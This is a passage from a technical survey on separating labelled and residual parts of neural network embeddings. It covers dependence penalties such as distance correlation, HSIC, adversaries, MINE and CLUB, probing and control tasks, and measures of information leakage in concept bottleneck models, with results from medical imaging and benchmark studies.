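The matrix Kⱼ contains the similarity between the labels of each pair of inputs, so the first sum rewards parts that give similar values to inputs with similar labels. The second sum adds up the squared covariances between parts and equals Cheung and colleagues' penalty up to a constant factor. For an unsupervised part, Kⱼ is the identity matrix, so the reward is the part's own variance.

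If λ is zero, each part is computed independently, so the residual is the result of ordinary principal component analysis, whatever labels the other parts follow. If λ is positive, the algorithm updates one part at a time, and each update has an exact solution. The update subtracts a multiple of the other parts' similarity matrices from Kⱼ, so the part being updated is less likely to use directions that the others already use.

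A toy case shows when this is enough. The data vary in only one direction, and two parts have the same labels except that the second set is scaled by c. Su and colleagues reduce the objective to

u + cv − λuv,

where u and v, both between 0 and 1, measure how much each part uses the direction. Take c = 0.5. If λ is below 0.5, the best choice is u = v = 1, and both parts hold the same information. If λ is above 0.5, the best choice is u = 1 and v = 0, so the part with the stronger labels keeps the direction and the other gives it up. A weak penalty can therefore leave a complete duplicate.

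In a simulation, Su and colleagues mixed three two-dimensional patterns (a pair of clusters, a grid and a ring) into 20 measurements. Only the clusters and the grid had labels. The grid varied most and dominated the results of the methods without a penalty. With the penalty, the unsupervised part recovered the ring, though one of its two dimensions also contained some information about the clusters.

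### Distance and kernel penalties

Distance correlation can detect curved relationships. For a batch of n images, it starts with a table of the distances between every pair of images in s, and another for r. It centres each table by subtracting the row and column averages and adding back the overall average. Calling the results A and B, it computes

dCov(s, r) = √[(1/n²) Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ] and dCor(s, r) = dCov(s, r) / √[dCov(s, s) · dCov(r, r)].

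Distance correlation lies between 0 and 1, and for full distributions it is zero only if s and r are independent. In the example with r = s², the covariance is zero but the distance correlation is about 0.56.

In the retinal study, Müller and colleagues used this penalty on 75,989 images of healthy eyes from 24,336 patients. Hospitals with different patients can also use different cameras, so a network might infer ethnicity from a camera's colour tint. Without the penalty, the ethnicity dimensions predicted the camera at 44 points above chance, almost as well as the camera dimensions did (47), but predicted ethnicity at only 9 points above chance. With the penalty, each set of dimensions predicted the other's factor less well but still predicted its own.

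They then built a model that also generates images, with 16 free dimensions for the rest of a patient's appearance. Without the penalty, these free dimensions contained some information about age and more about the camera. In the ethnicity version, the penalty lowered the score for predicting the camera by 7 points from the ethnicity dimensions and by 5 points from the free ones. Image quality stayed about the same.

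To test the age version, Müller and colleagues swapped the age dimensions between images, redrew the images, and used a classifier to sort them into three age groups. The classifier matched the new age label 66% of the time, close to its 70% accuracy on images without a swap. It matched the original label only 40% of the time, close to the 37% expected by chance, so little age information in the pictures came from the other dimensions.

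The penalty needed careful tuning. At λ = 2 or more, the age dimensions largely stopped representing age. Batches of 8 or 64 images removed less camera information from the age dimensions than larger batches did, and larger embeddings need even larger batches. Some camera information remained in the free dimensions, and images of Indian patients still clustered with images from one Canon camera in the ethnicity dimensions.

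The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) replaces distances with a similarity function, called a kernel, and multiplies centred tables of similarities in much the same way. The covariance penalty in sisPCA is HSIC with a linear kernel. If the kernel is Gaussian, exp(−w²‖x − x′‖²), HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. Su and colleagues tried the Gaussian version on their simulated patterns, and it did worse than the linear one. The supervised part for the clusters kept traces of the grid, and the residual collapsed to one dimension. The Gaussian version was also harder to optimise, with many local optima, and a simple implementation takes time proportional to n³ rather than n².

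Maximum mean discrepancy, another kernel measure, can miss dependence between the two parts if it compares the wrong distributions. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) includes a version that compares the distribution of values in one part with the distribution in the other. This penalty would be about zero even if r were an exact copy of s, because the two distributions would be identical. Measuring dependence requires comparing real pairs (s, r) with pairs whose members come from different images, as HSIC in effect does.

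### Adversarial removal

An adversary is a second network that tries to predict the known factor from r. The encoder trains on

task loss − λ × (adversary's prediction loss),

so it benefits when the adversary fails, while the adversary trains to succeed. A common implementation is a gradient reversal layer. It passes r to the adversary unchanged, but flips the sign of the training signal on its way back to the encoder.

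If the adversary perfectly predicted the probability of every factor value from r, the encoder could achieve its objective only by making r independent of the factor. In practice, training removes only the information that the adversary can detect, so a stronger probe trained afterward may still recover some information about the factor from r.

Whether an adversary detects that r depends on s also depends on the adversary's task. If s is −1, 0 or 1, with −1 and 1 equally likely, and r = s², an adversary that minimizes squared error should always predict 0, because s is 0 when r = 0 and averages 0 when r = 1. Even an unlimited adversary would therefore gain nothing from r. An adversary that classifies s as −1, 0 or 1 would detect the dependence, since r separates 0 from the other two values.

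### Minimising mutual information

Penalising I(s;r) directly would cover every kind of dependence, but a network has to estimate it from samples. Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a scoring network T on real pairs (s, r) and on shuffled pairs, in which s and r come from different inputs. The estimate is the largest value that T can reach for

(average of T over real pairs) − log(average of e^T over shuffled pairs).

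If T cannot tell the pairs apart, the estimate is zero. However, this expression is never higher than the true mutual information, so a low value can also mean that T is too weak. The retinal study therefore rejected such lower bounds as a basis for minimisation.

The contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB) estimates an upper bound on the mutual information between s and r. It trains a network q to predict r from s, then subtracts the average of log q(r|s) over shuffled pairs from its average over real pairs. Minimizing an upper bound makes more sense than minimizing a lower bound, but the result is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if q matches the true conditional distribution. With a learned q, CLUB is also an estimate that may miss some of the information s and r share.

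### How the methods compare

*Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging* (Müller, Fay and colleagues, 2024) compared several of these methods on two data sets where the main task was strongly correlated with a second factor. In the first, the task was to tell digits 0–4 from 5–9, and the second factor was thin or thick writing. In the other, the task was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, and the second factor was the patient's sex. The two labels matched in 95% of the training images, so in the digit data, for example, low digits were usually thin and high digits were usually thick.

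The table shows how accurately a classifier could predict the second factor from the part of the embedding meant for the main task, on test images without the correlation (50% is ideal). It also shows performance on the main task after reversing the correlation. "Rebalanced data" means training the network on the rare combinations more often, without a penalty.

| Method | Writing style read from digit part | Digit accuracy, reversed | Sex read from disease part | Disease AUC, reversed |
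|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 69.8% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 0.46 |
| Rebalanced data | 70.6% | 88.4% | 64.0% | 0.80 |
| Distance correlation | 57.8% | 87.1% | 75.7% | 0.53 |
| Adversary | 55.3% | 89.7% | 67.6% | 0.67 |
| MINE | 48.9% | 94.2% | 56.4% | 0.88 |

MINE did best despite the theoretical objection to it, but it took longer to train because its scoring network needs many updates for each encoder update. Distance correlation worked on the digits but hardly at all on the X-rays. Batch size may be part of the reason. The digit batches had 900 images and the X-ray batches had 64, a size that was too small in the retinal study.

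Rebalancing made the digit task more robust, but writing style could still be decoded just as well, so good performance after a data shift does not show that a part of the embedding is free of other factors. The later benchmark by Müller and Berens, which adds retinal scans, also found differences between embeddings that did not appear in classification scores.

These comparisons concern two labelled parts, but r has no labels in the hybrid concept bottleneck models that Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) studied in *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*. They compared an unpenalised residual with three remedies: a cross-covariance penalty, partial whitening applied to s and r together, and CLUB. During training, the final predictor received the true concept values, and the task loss could change the residual but not the concept predictions.

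One task was to sort pictures of objects into 100 classes, using 20 broader categories as the concepts. Each category contains five classes, so knowing the category still leaves a one-in-five guess, and r must supply the information needed to choose among them. The other task in the table was to identify a bird's species from attributes that are sufficient to determine it. After training, Zabounidis and colleagues replaced the predicted concepts with either the true values or those predicted for a random other image. If the model relies on s, random concepts should greatly reduce its accuracy.

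| Model | Objects: normal | Objects: true concepts | Objects: random concepts | Birds: normal | Birds: true concepts | Birds: random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No residual | 11% | 20% | 1% | 75% | 99% | 2% |
| Residual, no penalty | 60% | 72% | 59% | 79% | 93% | 75% |
| Cross-covariance | 60% | 73% | 59% | 79% | 94% | 61% |
| Whitening | 60% | 68% | 59% | 79% | 96% | 60% |
| CLUB | 60% | 83% | 8% | 76% | 96% | 19% |

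On the objects, the two linear remedies had almost no effect. Their models were still right 59% of the time with random categories, so r must have contained the category as well as the class within it. With CLUB, accuracy fell to 8% with random categories and rose to 83% with true ones. Normal accuracy did not reveal this difference, because it was the same for all four residual models. On the birds, whitening matched CLUB with true concepts, and only the test with random concepts showed how much its model still relied on r.

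The paper's formula for the cross-covariance penalty leaves out the covariance between dimension i of s and dimension i of r, so r₁ could copy s₁ without being penalized. If the code leaves it out too, a complete penalty might have done better in the comparison.

CLUB also reduced normal accuracy on knee X-rays from 72% to 67%, below the 69% of a model with no residual, though it raised accuracy with true concepts from 78% to 94%. On birds with the original, noisy annotations, it reduced accuracy from 76% to 73%. Zabounidis and colleagues attribute this to the penalty forcing the predictor to use incorrect concepts.

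They also tested which measure of dependence better predicts accuracy with true concepts. For object models with 8 to 32 residual dimensions, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while cross-covariance explained at most 13%. On the bird data, cross-covariance predicted accuracy better at five of seven residual sizes. Each comparison uses a few methods and three runs per model, and the mutual information estimates came from CLUB, which one of the methods was trained to minimise.

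### When a known factor is correlated with an unlabelled one

So far, removing all information about s from r has been the goal. But known factors are often correlated with properties nobody has annotated, and a residual cannot be independent of s and still fully represent such a property. Let h be an unlabelled factor. If I(r;s) = 0, then

I(r;h) ≤ I(r;h,s) = I(r;s) + I(r;h|s) = I(r;h|s) ≤ H(h|s).

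So r can hold only as much information about h as remains uncertain once s is known. If each hospital had its own camera and treated a single ethnic group, knowing the camera would reveal the patient's ethnicity. A residual independent of the camera could then contain no information about ethnicity, including real differences in eye pigment between ethnic groups.

The model as a whole does not always lose this information. In the earlier example of writers who slant their 1s more than their 0s, r can store how slanted a digit is relative to others in its class, and the decoder can combine this with s to draw the right slant. But r then no longer represents slant itself, and changing the class with r fixed also changes the slant. The object classifier trained with CLUB may work similarly. If r holds only which of a category's five classes is present, the same value of r refers to a different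 class in each category, which would explain the drop to 8% with random categories.

Su and colleagues encountered this problem in data on chemical marks on DNA from 9,725 tumours of 33 types. They trained one part of the embedding to follow the patient's age and another to follow the cancer type, which are biologically linked. With no penalty, the strongest correlation between age and any dimension of the cancer part was 0.23. At λ = 1, it fell to 0.10, and the cancer types stayed about as well separated. At λ = 10, the correlation was no lower, at 0.12, but the separation score for cancer types had dropped from 0.107 to 0.097. They conclude that removing the age signal inevitably loses some information about cancer type.

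Su and colleagues' analysis of 569 breast tumours shows why such a loss can be hard to judge. They trained one part of the embedding to follow the size of the cell nuclei and the other to follow their symmetry, without using the diagnosis. The symmetry part scored 0.408 at separating benign from malignant tumours without a penalty, but only 0.034 when a penalty kept it separate from the size part. The raw symmetry measurements scored 0.092, so Su and colleagues reasonably infer that most of the apparent link between symmetry and cancer came from size. But 0.034 is below 0.092, so the penalty may also have removed some real information about symmetry.

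A dependence penalty applies equally to correlations caused by the way hospitals collect data and correlations caused by biology. Rebalancing the training data can weaken an accidental correlation before the penalty is applied, and Müller and Berens found that combining rebalancing with a separation method worked better than rebalancing alone. But rebalancing needs labels for both factors, so it cannot protect a property of r that nobody has annotated.

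## How can one test whether each part contains only what it should?

A separation penalty close to zero means only that one measure of dependence was low on the training data. Researchers therefore also test the finished network with new inputs and with classifiers that were not used in its training. Some of these tests check whether a classifier can predict the known factors from the residual part r. Others check whether the supervised part s contains more information than its labels, for example whether a classifier can predict the species from a number trained to indicate wing colour.

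### Reading the known factors from the residual

To probe r, researchers freeze the network, train a probe on some labelled inputs and test it on others. A linear probe uses a weighted sum of the dimensions of r. A nonlinear probe, usually a network with one or two hidden layers, can also use curved relationships and interactions between dimensions.

*An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* reports linear probes on data sets in which every factor is known, which let it treat some factors as labelled and hide the others. For pictures of simple 3D shapes, three numbers in a ten-number embedding followed the colours of the floor, the wall and the object, with 1,000 labels for each. The other seven, which were free, would ideally hold the object's size, shape and viewing angle. The paper's table compares its method with that of Locatello and colleagues, whose label loss does not apply to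 the free dimensions, and with LORD, an earlier method that assumes every image has labels.

| Read from r | Chance | Locatello and colleagues | LORD | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor colour (known) | 10% | 100% | 96% | 11% |
| Wall colour (known) | 10% | 100% | 87% | 12% |
| Object colour (known) | 10% | 87% | 35% | 14% |
| Size (hidden) | 13% | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Shape (hidden) | 25% | 29% | 38% | 97% |
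| Viewing angle (hidden) | 7% | 59% | 20% | 79% |

With the method of Locatello and colleagues, the residual r contained the colours that s was supposed to contain, and little about size or shape. The new method limits how much information r can hold by penalising large values and adding noise. Without that limit, the three colour readings from r rose to 23%, 28% and 18%.

The last three rows matter because an empty residual would also pass the test for known factors. On small drawings of flat shapes, probes recovered the horizontal and vertical positions from the new method's residual r only 4% of the time, against a chance level of 3%. But they could barely recover the hidden factors either, scoring 6% for orientation (chance is 2.5%) and 40% for shape (chance is 33%). Either r had lost this information, or it held it in a form that a linear probe cannot use. On pictures of cars, r also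 retained some information about a known factor, and a probe recovered the annotated viewing angle 28% of the time, with 24 possible angles.

### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A probe gives a lower bound on mutual information. Suppose it gives each possible value of a known factor C a probability, and let L be its average loss on new data, in bits. Then

I(r; C) ≥ H(C) − L.

For a factor that is true half the time, H(C) is 1 bit. If a probe has a loss of 0.3 bits, r holds at least 0.7 bits of information about the factor. A probe that always predicts 50% has a loss of 1 bit, so it shows only that r holds at least 0 bits, which is always true.

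A linear probe can completely miss a factor that r fully determines. Suppose r has two dimensions, each independently 1 or −1 with equal probability, and the factor is true when they match. Either dimension alone gives no information about the factor. The best linear probe on both, fitted by logistic regression, predicts a probability of 50% for every input. A network with one hidden layer can learn the rule and be right every time.

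Linear probes are especially uninformative after linear erasure or a covariance penalty, because the probe then repeats the training objective instead of testing it.

A probe can also find information in r without becoming more accurate. Suppose 10% of birds have a certain attribute, and knowing r raises that probability to 18% for half of the images and lowers it to 2% for the other half. No probability crosses 50%, so the probe always predicts "no" and is right 90% of the time, just as it would be without r. Yet r contains about 0.06 bits of information about the attribute, which would show up in the probe's loss.

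A claim that the residual r is free of a factor requires testing r with several kinds of probe, using enough labelled data, and measuring the probes' loss as well as their accuracy. It also requires a probe for something that r should contain. Even then, the claim covers only information that those probes could have detected.

### Control tasks

A successful probe can also mislead, because a powerful one may learn the answers itself instead of reading them from the embedding. Hewitt and Liang (2019) addressed this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Researchers often probe a language model's embeddings of words for grammatical properties such as part of speech. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, kept it the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it.

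Training would not have put these tags into the embeddings, so a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. They found that popular probes were not selective, and that dropout, a common regularisation method, did little to make nonlinear probes more selective.

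One can apply the same idea to the bird data, where every training image of a species has the same attributes. One could randomly assign a made-up attribute to each of the 200 species and probe r for it. If the probe recovers the made-up attribute as well as it recovers wing colour, then r probably identifies the species, and the probe has memorised which attribute goes with each species. Wing colour is still readable from r in this case, but the result suggests that r has no separate encoding of it that one could remove without also removing information about the species.

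Control tasks do not help with a failed probe. They only put a high score in context.

### What leakage means

Probes on s need a different standard, since s is supposed to be informative about its own factor. They should test for leakage, which is information in a representation beyond what its factor carries. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) defines two forms of leakage. Let Cᵢ be the true value of factor i, Ĉᵢ the representation the network learned for it, and Y the task label.

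- Leakage between factors: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ).
- Task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y).

Each definition has the true factor on the right-hand side because annotations overlap. A black animal is also dark, so even a perfect "black" score gives some information about the "dark" annotation. Leakage is only the information beyond what the true factor gives.

A small example shows why accuracy does not reveal it. Take a yes–no factor that is independent of a yes–no label, with all four combinations equally common, and suppose the network gives the factor these scores:

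| Factor | Label | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | 0.9 |
| True | No | 0.6 |
| False | Yes | 0.4 |
| False | No | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the score identifies the factor every time. Its AUC is also perfect, since every true case scores above every false one. The true factor is independent of the label, so I(C; Y) = 0. But the score determines the label, because 0.9 and 0.4 always mean "yes" and 0.6 and 0.1 always mean "no". So I(Ĉ; Y) = 1 bit, all of it leakage. A task predictor can predict every label correctly from this score alone, and a person reading the score would wrongly conclude that the factor determines the label.

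### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained models on the knee X-ray task of Koh and colleagues with only one of the ten clinical variables in the bottleneck. For comparison, they predicted the arthritis grade from the variable's true value. If the bottleneck passed on only that variable, the models should not predict the grade much better than the true value does.

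The jointly trained models did far better than predictions from the true values. Their typical errors ranged from 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the variable, compared with 0.59 to 0.80. With all ten variables, the joint model's error was 0.42, so a single number that was supposed to describe one feature of the knee was almost as useful as all ten.

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed this to joint training, which rewards the network for storing task information in the bottleneck. In sequential training, the network learns the variables before the task predictor is trained, so it is not rewarded for this. They judged the sequential models similar to the comparison. Their figures leave some doubt, because the sequential models had lower errors than the true values for nine of the ten variables, by 0.02 to 0.09, and tied on the other.

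They also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects an output. The map for a bird's wing pattern covered the whole bird, and the map for leg colour missed the leg, even in an independently trained model. They warn that the mapping methods may be at fault. In *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, Sinha and Zhang (2025) describe a more direct test by Raman and colleagues, who covered up part of the image. The models still gave values for fully hidden attributes, so they must have used something else in the picture to infer those values.

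Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage can occur without joint training. Their task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and their two factors were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed all fours and fives from the data, so both factors were false for every image and could not help with the task. They trained the factor network first, without the task, and then trained a second network to predict parity from the first network's two scores. The second network was right 69% of the time, against an expected 50%.

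A score depends on how far an input lies from the boundary between "4" and "not 4", and different digits lie at different distances. The "4" score correlated at −0.72 with the direction in which the images vary most, and that direction alone predicted parity with 86% accuracy. Any continuous score can carry information about how the data are laid out, even if the task had no influence on its training.

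Mahinpei and colleagues found the same effect with meaningless factors. They drew random boundaries through the space of images and used the side on which an image fell as a factor. With 100 such factors, the true yes–no values predicted parity with 78% accuracy, and the network's continuous scores predicted it with 92%. Only the gap between the two is leakage under the definitions above. The 78% shows that a long enough list of exact labels can also describe an image in detail. (Sinha and Zhang's survey reports that yes–no values leaked more than continuous scores, but the results of Mahinpei and colleagues show the opposite.)

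### Does a spare dimension absorb the leakage?

If s leaks because the annotations are incomplete, adding a residual might stop the leak. Mahinpei and colleagues tested for this kind of leakage with three independent yes–no factors and a label that is "yes" when at least two of them are true. They annotated only two factors. When those two agree, they determine the label, and when they disagree, the label depends on the missing factor. Knowing both annotated factors perfectly therefore allows only 75% accuracy. A jointly trained bottleneck with just two numbers was more than 90% accurate, so the two numbers must have carried information about the missing factor.

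The table shows how well each supervised number predicted the third factor, as an AUC. Since the factors are independent, the ideal value is 0.5.

| Model | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Two factors annotated, no spare dimension | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Two factors annotated, one spare dimension | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| All three factors annotated | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Mahinpei and colleagues correctly conclude that the spare dimension does not prevent leakage. But it did remove more than half of the extra leakage that came from the missing annotation. The other leakage was present even with complete annotations.

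They also report that the spare dimension did not reliably align with the missing factor, since its average AUC was 0.4 ± 0.4. This figure is hard to interpret because nothing fixes the sign of an unlabelled dimension. An AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since low values then mark the factor's presence. With such a wide spread, many runs must have been far from 0.5, so the spare dimension may often have captured the factor with either sign. A probe trained separately for each run would have shown whether it did.

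### Scoring leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues proposed two scores in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (2023). One of them, the oracle impurity score (OIS), uses a small network for each ordered pair of factors (i, j) to predict the true value of factor j from the learned representation of factor i. It then compares the resulting table of AUCs with a table computed the same way from the true values of factor i. With the 112 bird attributes, this takes 12,432 networks.

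The niche impurity score (NIS) measures information spread over several dimensions. For each factor, one sets aside the dimensions most closely related to it, tries to predict the factor from the others, and averages the result over different cut-offs. According to *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026), a score of 0.5 corresponds to random guessing, and a score of 1 means that information about the factors is dispersed over many representations.

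Neither score measures task leakage, so neither would detect the problem in the example with four scores. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two alternatives that follow the information definitions closely. Their concepts-task leakage (CTL) for factor i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(Ĉᵢ; Y) − I(Cᵢ; Y)] / H(Y)),

and interconcept leakage (ICL) for factors i and j is

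ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(Ĉᵢ; Ĉⱼ)/√(H(Ĉᵢ)H(Ĉⱼ)) − I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ)/√(H(Cᵢ)H(Cⱼ))).

The division keeps CTL and ICL between 0 and 1, and the overall scores average CTL over factors and ICL over pairs of factors. In the example, CTL is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest value. ICL differs slightly from the definition of leakage between factors because it compares two predicted scores, so it also rises when both scores leak the task label.

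Parisini and colleagues first checked the scores on models designed so that they cannot leak, with parts trained independently and only yes–no values in the bottleneck. CTL and ICL were close to zero on these models, as they should be. OIS was not close to zero, and on several data sets it was about as high as for models that leaked a lot. NIS was also very high for the models that cannot leak.

They then compared the scores with the damage leakage does when someone inserts true factor values. They measured this damage as the accuracy gap between a task predictor trained on the true values and the model's own predictor when given those values. Ordinary evaluation can miss this gap. Two models of simple 3D shapes both predicted the factors and the task perfectly, but the gap was zero for one and 67 percentage points for the other.

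Across eight data settings, CTL's correlation with this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in all of them. The correlation for OIS ranged from −0.06 to 0.82 and was significant in three. The correlation for ICL was significant in five settings but slightly lower than that for OIS in three, so the evidence for replacing OIS is stronger for CTL than for ICL. CTL's lowest correlation, 0.49, came from skin images, one of the two real data sets.

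Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, use a different quantity:

I(Y; Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C).

Here C and Ĉ stand for all the factors together. The formula measures how much the learned scores reduce uncertainty about the label once every annotation is known. To estimate it, one trains a classifier to predict the label from the true factors and another to predict it from the true factors plus the scores, then subtracts the second classifier's loss from the first's.

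Makonnen and colleagues' measure can detect leakage that CTL misses. Suppose a task has four equally common classes, defined by an annotated yes-or-no factor and an independent one without annotations. If the annotated factor's score follows the unannotated factor instead, it carries 1 bit about the class, the same amount as the true factor, so CTL is zero. Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit. It also includes information that appears only when several scores are combined. But it does not detect leakage between annotated factors, because it is calculated as if all the annotations were already known.

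Makonnen and colleagues tested the mutual information estimate on synthetic data in which they controlled how much extra information leaked into the scores. They used 500 to 10,000 examples, 50 or 200 factors and 30 levels of leakage. The estimate generally fell as they reduced the leakage, but how reliably depended on the classifier. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, was the most dependable. Random forests often gave negative values, which are impossible for mutual information.

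The estimate can be negative because each classifier's loss overestimates the corresponding uncertainty. The difference between the losses is too low if the classifier with more inputs overestimates by more, and too high if the other one does. The estimate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound. The tests mainly checked whether the estimate moved in the right direction, not whether it gave the right number of bits.

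Mutual information is also harder to compare when a model represents each factor by a vector instead of a single score, because estimates are biased by an amount that depends on the number of dimensions. Parisini and colleagues therefore do not subtract the value for a yes–no annotation from the value for a vector, and they compare models that use vectors only with each other. The same bias affects attempts to measure a large residual in bits.

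A model can have a low leakage score without relying on its factors. *Measuring What Matters* computed CTL and ICL for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary bottleneck model had a CTL of 0.052, and a design that represents factors by probability distributions had the highest, 0.108. An energy-based design scored only 0.002, because it predicts the label from the image and not from its factors. A hybrid model that sent all its task information through r could achieve an equally low score for s. Interpreting a leakage score for s therefore also requires testing how much the prediction depends on r.

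### Reducing leakage

The easiest remedy is to give the labels more weight. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage fell as the weight rose, but levelled off above zero. At very high weights, the models learned the task poorly or leaked more again. Removing a significant share of the annotated factors raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a task predictor too simple for the true relationship between factors and label raised it in 7 of 9. In both cases, the network can improve its predictions by storing the missing information in the scores.

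Binary scores are a stronger remedy. If the bottleneck rounds each score to 0 or 1, then 0.9 and 0.6 in the example both become 1, 0.4 and 0.1 both become 0, and the bit about the label is gone. Prediction errors can still leak a little information about the label. Suppose the rounded prediction is always right except that, when the label is "yes", it reports a false factor as true 20% of the time. The prediction is 95% accurate overall and carries about 0.007 bits about the label, which is tiny for one factor but can add up over a hundred.

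Rounding usually lowers accuracy, because it also removes real uncertainty and any information the annotations lack. Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022) tried to recover both in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*. According to Makonnen and colleagues, the model predicts the binary factors one after another, each depending on the earlier ones, so it can represent correlations between factors without continuous scores. It also has a side channel of binary values for task information that the annotations don't cover. This side channel is a residual, so the probes described above apply to it too.

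*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar et al., 2025) keeps continuous values and adds an information penalty. It draws on information theory, where a representation is sufficient if it keeps all the information about its factor and minimal if it keeps no other information. The usual label loss encourages only sufficiency. If zᵢ is the representation of factor cᵢ and x is the input, a minimal representation has I(zᵢ; x | cᵢ) = 0, which means that once the factor is known, zᵢ contains no further information about the input.

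This quantity is hard to compute, but it has an upper bound that a network can minimise:

I(zᵢ; x | cᵢ) ≤ average of KL( p(zᵢ|x) ‖ q(zᵢ|cᵢ) ).

KL measures how much two distributions differ. Here, p(zᵢ|x) is the encoder's output for an input x, and q(zᵢ|cᵢ) is a single target distribution for each value of the factor cᵢ. If both are bell curves with the same spread σ, the penalty is the squared distance between their centres, divided by 2σ². In the example, the penalty would pull 0.9 and 0.6 towards one value and 0.4 and 0.1 towards another. Unlike rounding, it can be applied gradually. Almudévar and colleagues describe rounding as an ad hoc version of the same idea.

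Without a residual, either remedy can also remove information that the task needs, which is partly why Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is harmless.

### Older disentanglement scores

Papers on disentanglement have long used three other scores, DCI, MIG and SAP. All of them compare individual dimensions of an embedding with factors whose true values are known.

- **DCI** trains predictors for the factors and records how important each dimension is for each factor. Disentanglement is high if each dimension matters for only one factor, completeness is high if each factor depends on only one dimension, and informativeness measures how well the embedding predicts the factors. (Completeness has a different meaning here than in work on bottleneck models.)
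- **MIG**, the mutual information gap, finds the two dimensions that share the most information with a factor. It subtracts the second value from the first, divides by the factor's uncertainty, and averages over factors.
- **SAP** does much the same with prediction scores, subtracting the score of the second-best single dimension from that of the best.

The three scores can differ widely for the same method. On the 3D shapes, the method introduced in *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* scored 1.00 on MIG and on all parts of DCI, but only 0.30 on SAP.

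These scores work for s, where each dimension has an assigned factor. They are of little use for a residual r, mainly because they need true values for the factors in it, and an unlabelled residual has none. Even on test data with such values, they penalise r for mixing factors within a dimension, which r is allowed to do. Suppose r holds the slant and stroke width of a digit in two dimensions, rotated by 45 degrees as in the earlier example. Both dimensions then carry the same amount of information about slant, so the MIG for slant is zero, although r contains exactly what it should. *An Image is Worth More Than a Thousand Words* used linear probes on r for this reason.

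MIG can also be high when r duplicates information in s. If one dimension of s identifies the digit and a single dimension of r copies it, MIG falls to zero, exposing the duplication. But if the same information is spread over hundreds of dimensions of r, each one alone contains almost no information about the digit. MIG then stays high, even though a probe on all of r could easily recover the digit.

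No data set of photographs labels everything, but one can edit one factor and use existing classifiers to see what else changes. The same paper did this for faces with classifiers for 40 attributes. A low score for unwanted changes means little unless the intended edit also worked. In the gender edits, LORD had the lowest score, 0.36, compared with 0.44 for the new method and 0.78 for an editing method called StyleCLIP. But LORD hardly changed the gender, with an edit strength of 0.04, compared with 0.20 for the new method and 0.57 for StyleCLIP.

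### What each test detects and misses

| Test | Detects | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on r | Known factors that a weighted sum of dimensions can recover | Curved or combined patterns; whether the model uses the information |
| Nonlinear probe on r | Many curved and combined patterns as well | Patterns that need a larger probe or more data; whether the model uses the information |
| Control task | Probes that succeed by memorising | Information that the probe failed to find |
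| Comparison with predictions from true values | Task information in s beyond the annotations | Leakage that errors in the predicted factors offset |
| OIS | One factor's score revealing another factor | Task leakage; small differences between models |
| NIS | A factor spread over dimensions meant for others | Task leakage; it is also high for models that do not leak |
| CTL | A score with more task information than its true factor | Information that appears only when scores are combined; anything in r |
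| ICL | Scores that overlap more than their true factors do | Task information in a single score; anything in r |
| I(Y; Ĉ given C) | Task information in all scores together, beyond all annotations | Leakage between annotated factors; anything in r, unless r is included in Ĉ |
| DCI, MIG, SAP | Whether annotated factors have their own dimensions | Factors without annotations; with MIG and SAP, copies spread thinly over r |

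## How much of a prediction do the known factors explain?

Tests for leakage and separation don't measure how much of an answer comes from the known factors. "How much comes from them" can mean how well the known factors alone could predict the answer, or how much a particular model relies on them. A model may rely on them very little even when they would be enough to predict the answer.

### What the annotations leave out

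Let Y be the task label, X the input and C the true values of the known factors. The information that the input and the factors together give about the label is the sum of two terms:

I(Y; X, C) = I(Y; C) + I(Y; X | C).

The first term is the information the factors provide on their own. The second is the information the input adds once the factors are known, so it measures what the annotations miss. Espinosa Zarlenga calls a set of factors complete if the second term is close to zero.

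In the earlier example from Mahinpei and colleagues, with two of three factors annotated, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The annotated factors determine the label half the time and otherwise leave both values equally likely, so I(Y; C) is 0.5 bits. If the input shows all three factors, I(Y; X | C) is the other 0.5 bits. Debot and Marra (2025) explain in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* that Havasi and colleagues turned I(Y; C) into a score by dividing it by the sum of the two terms. In this example, the score is 0.5.

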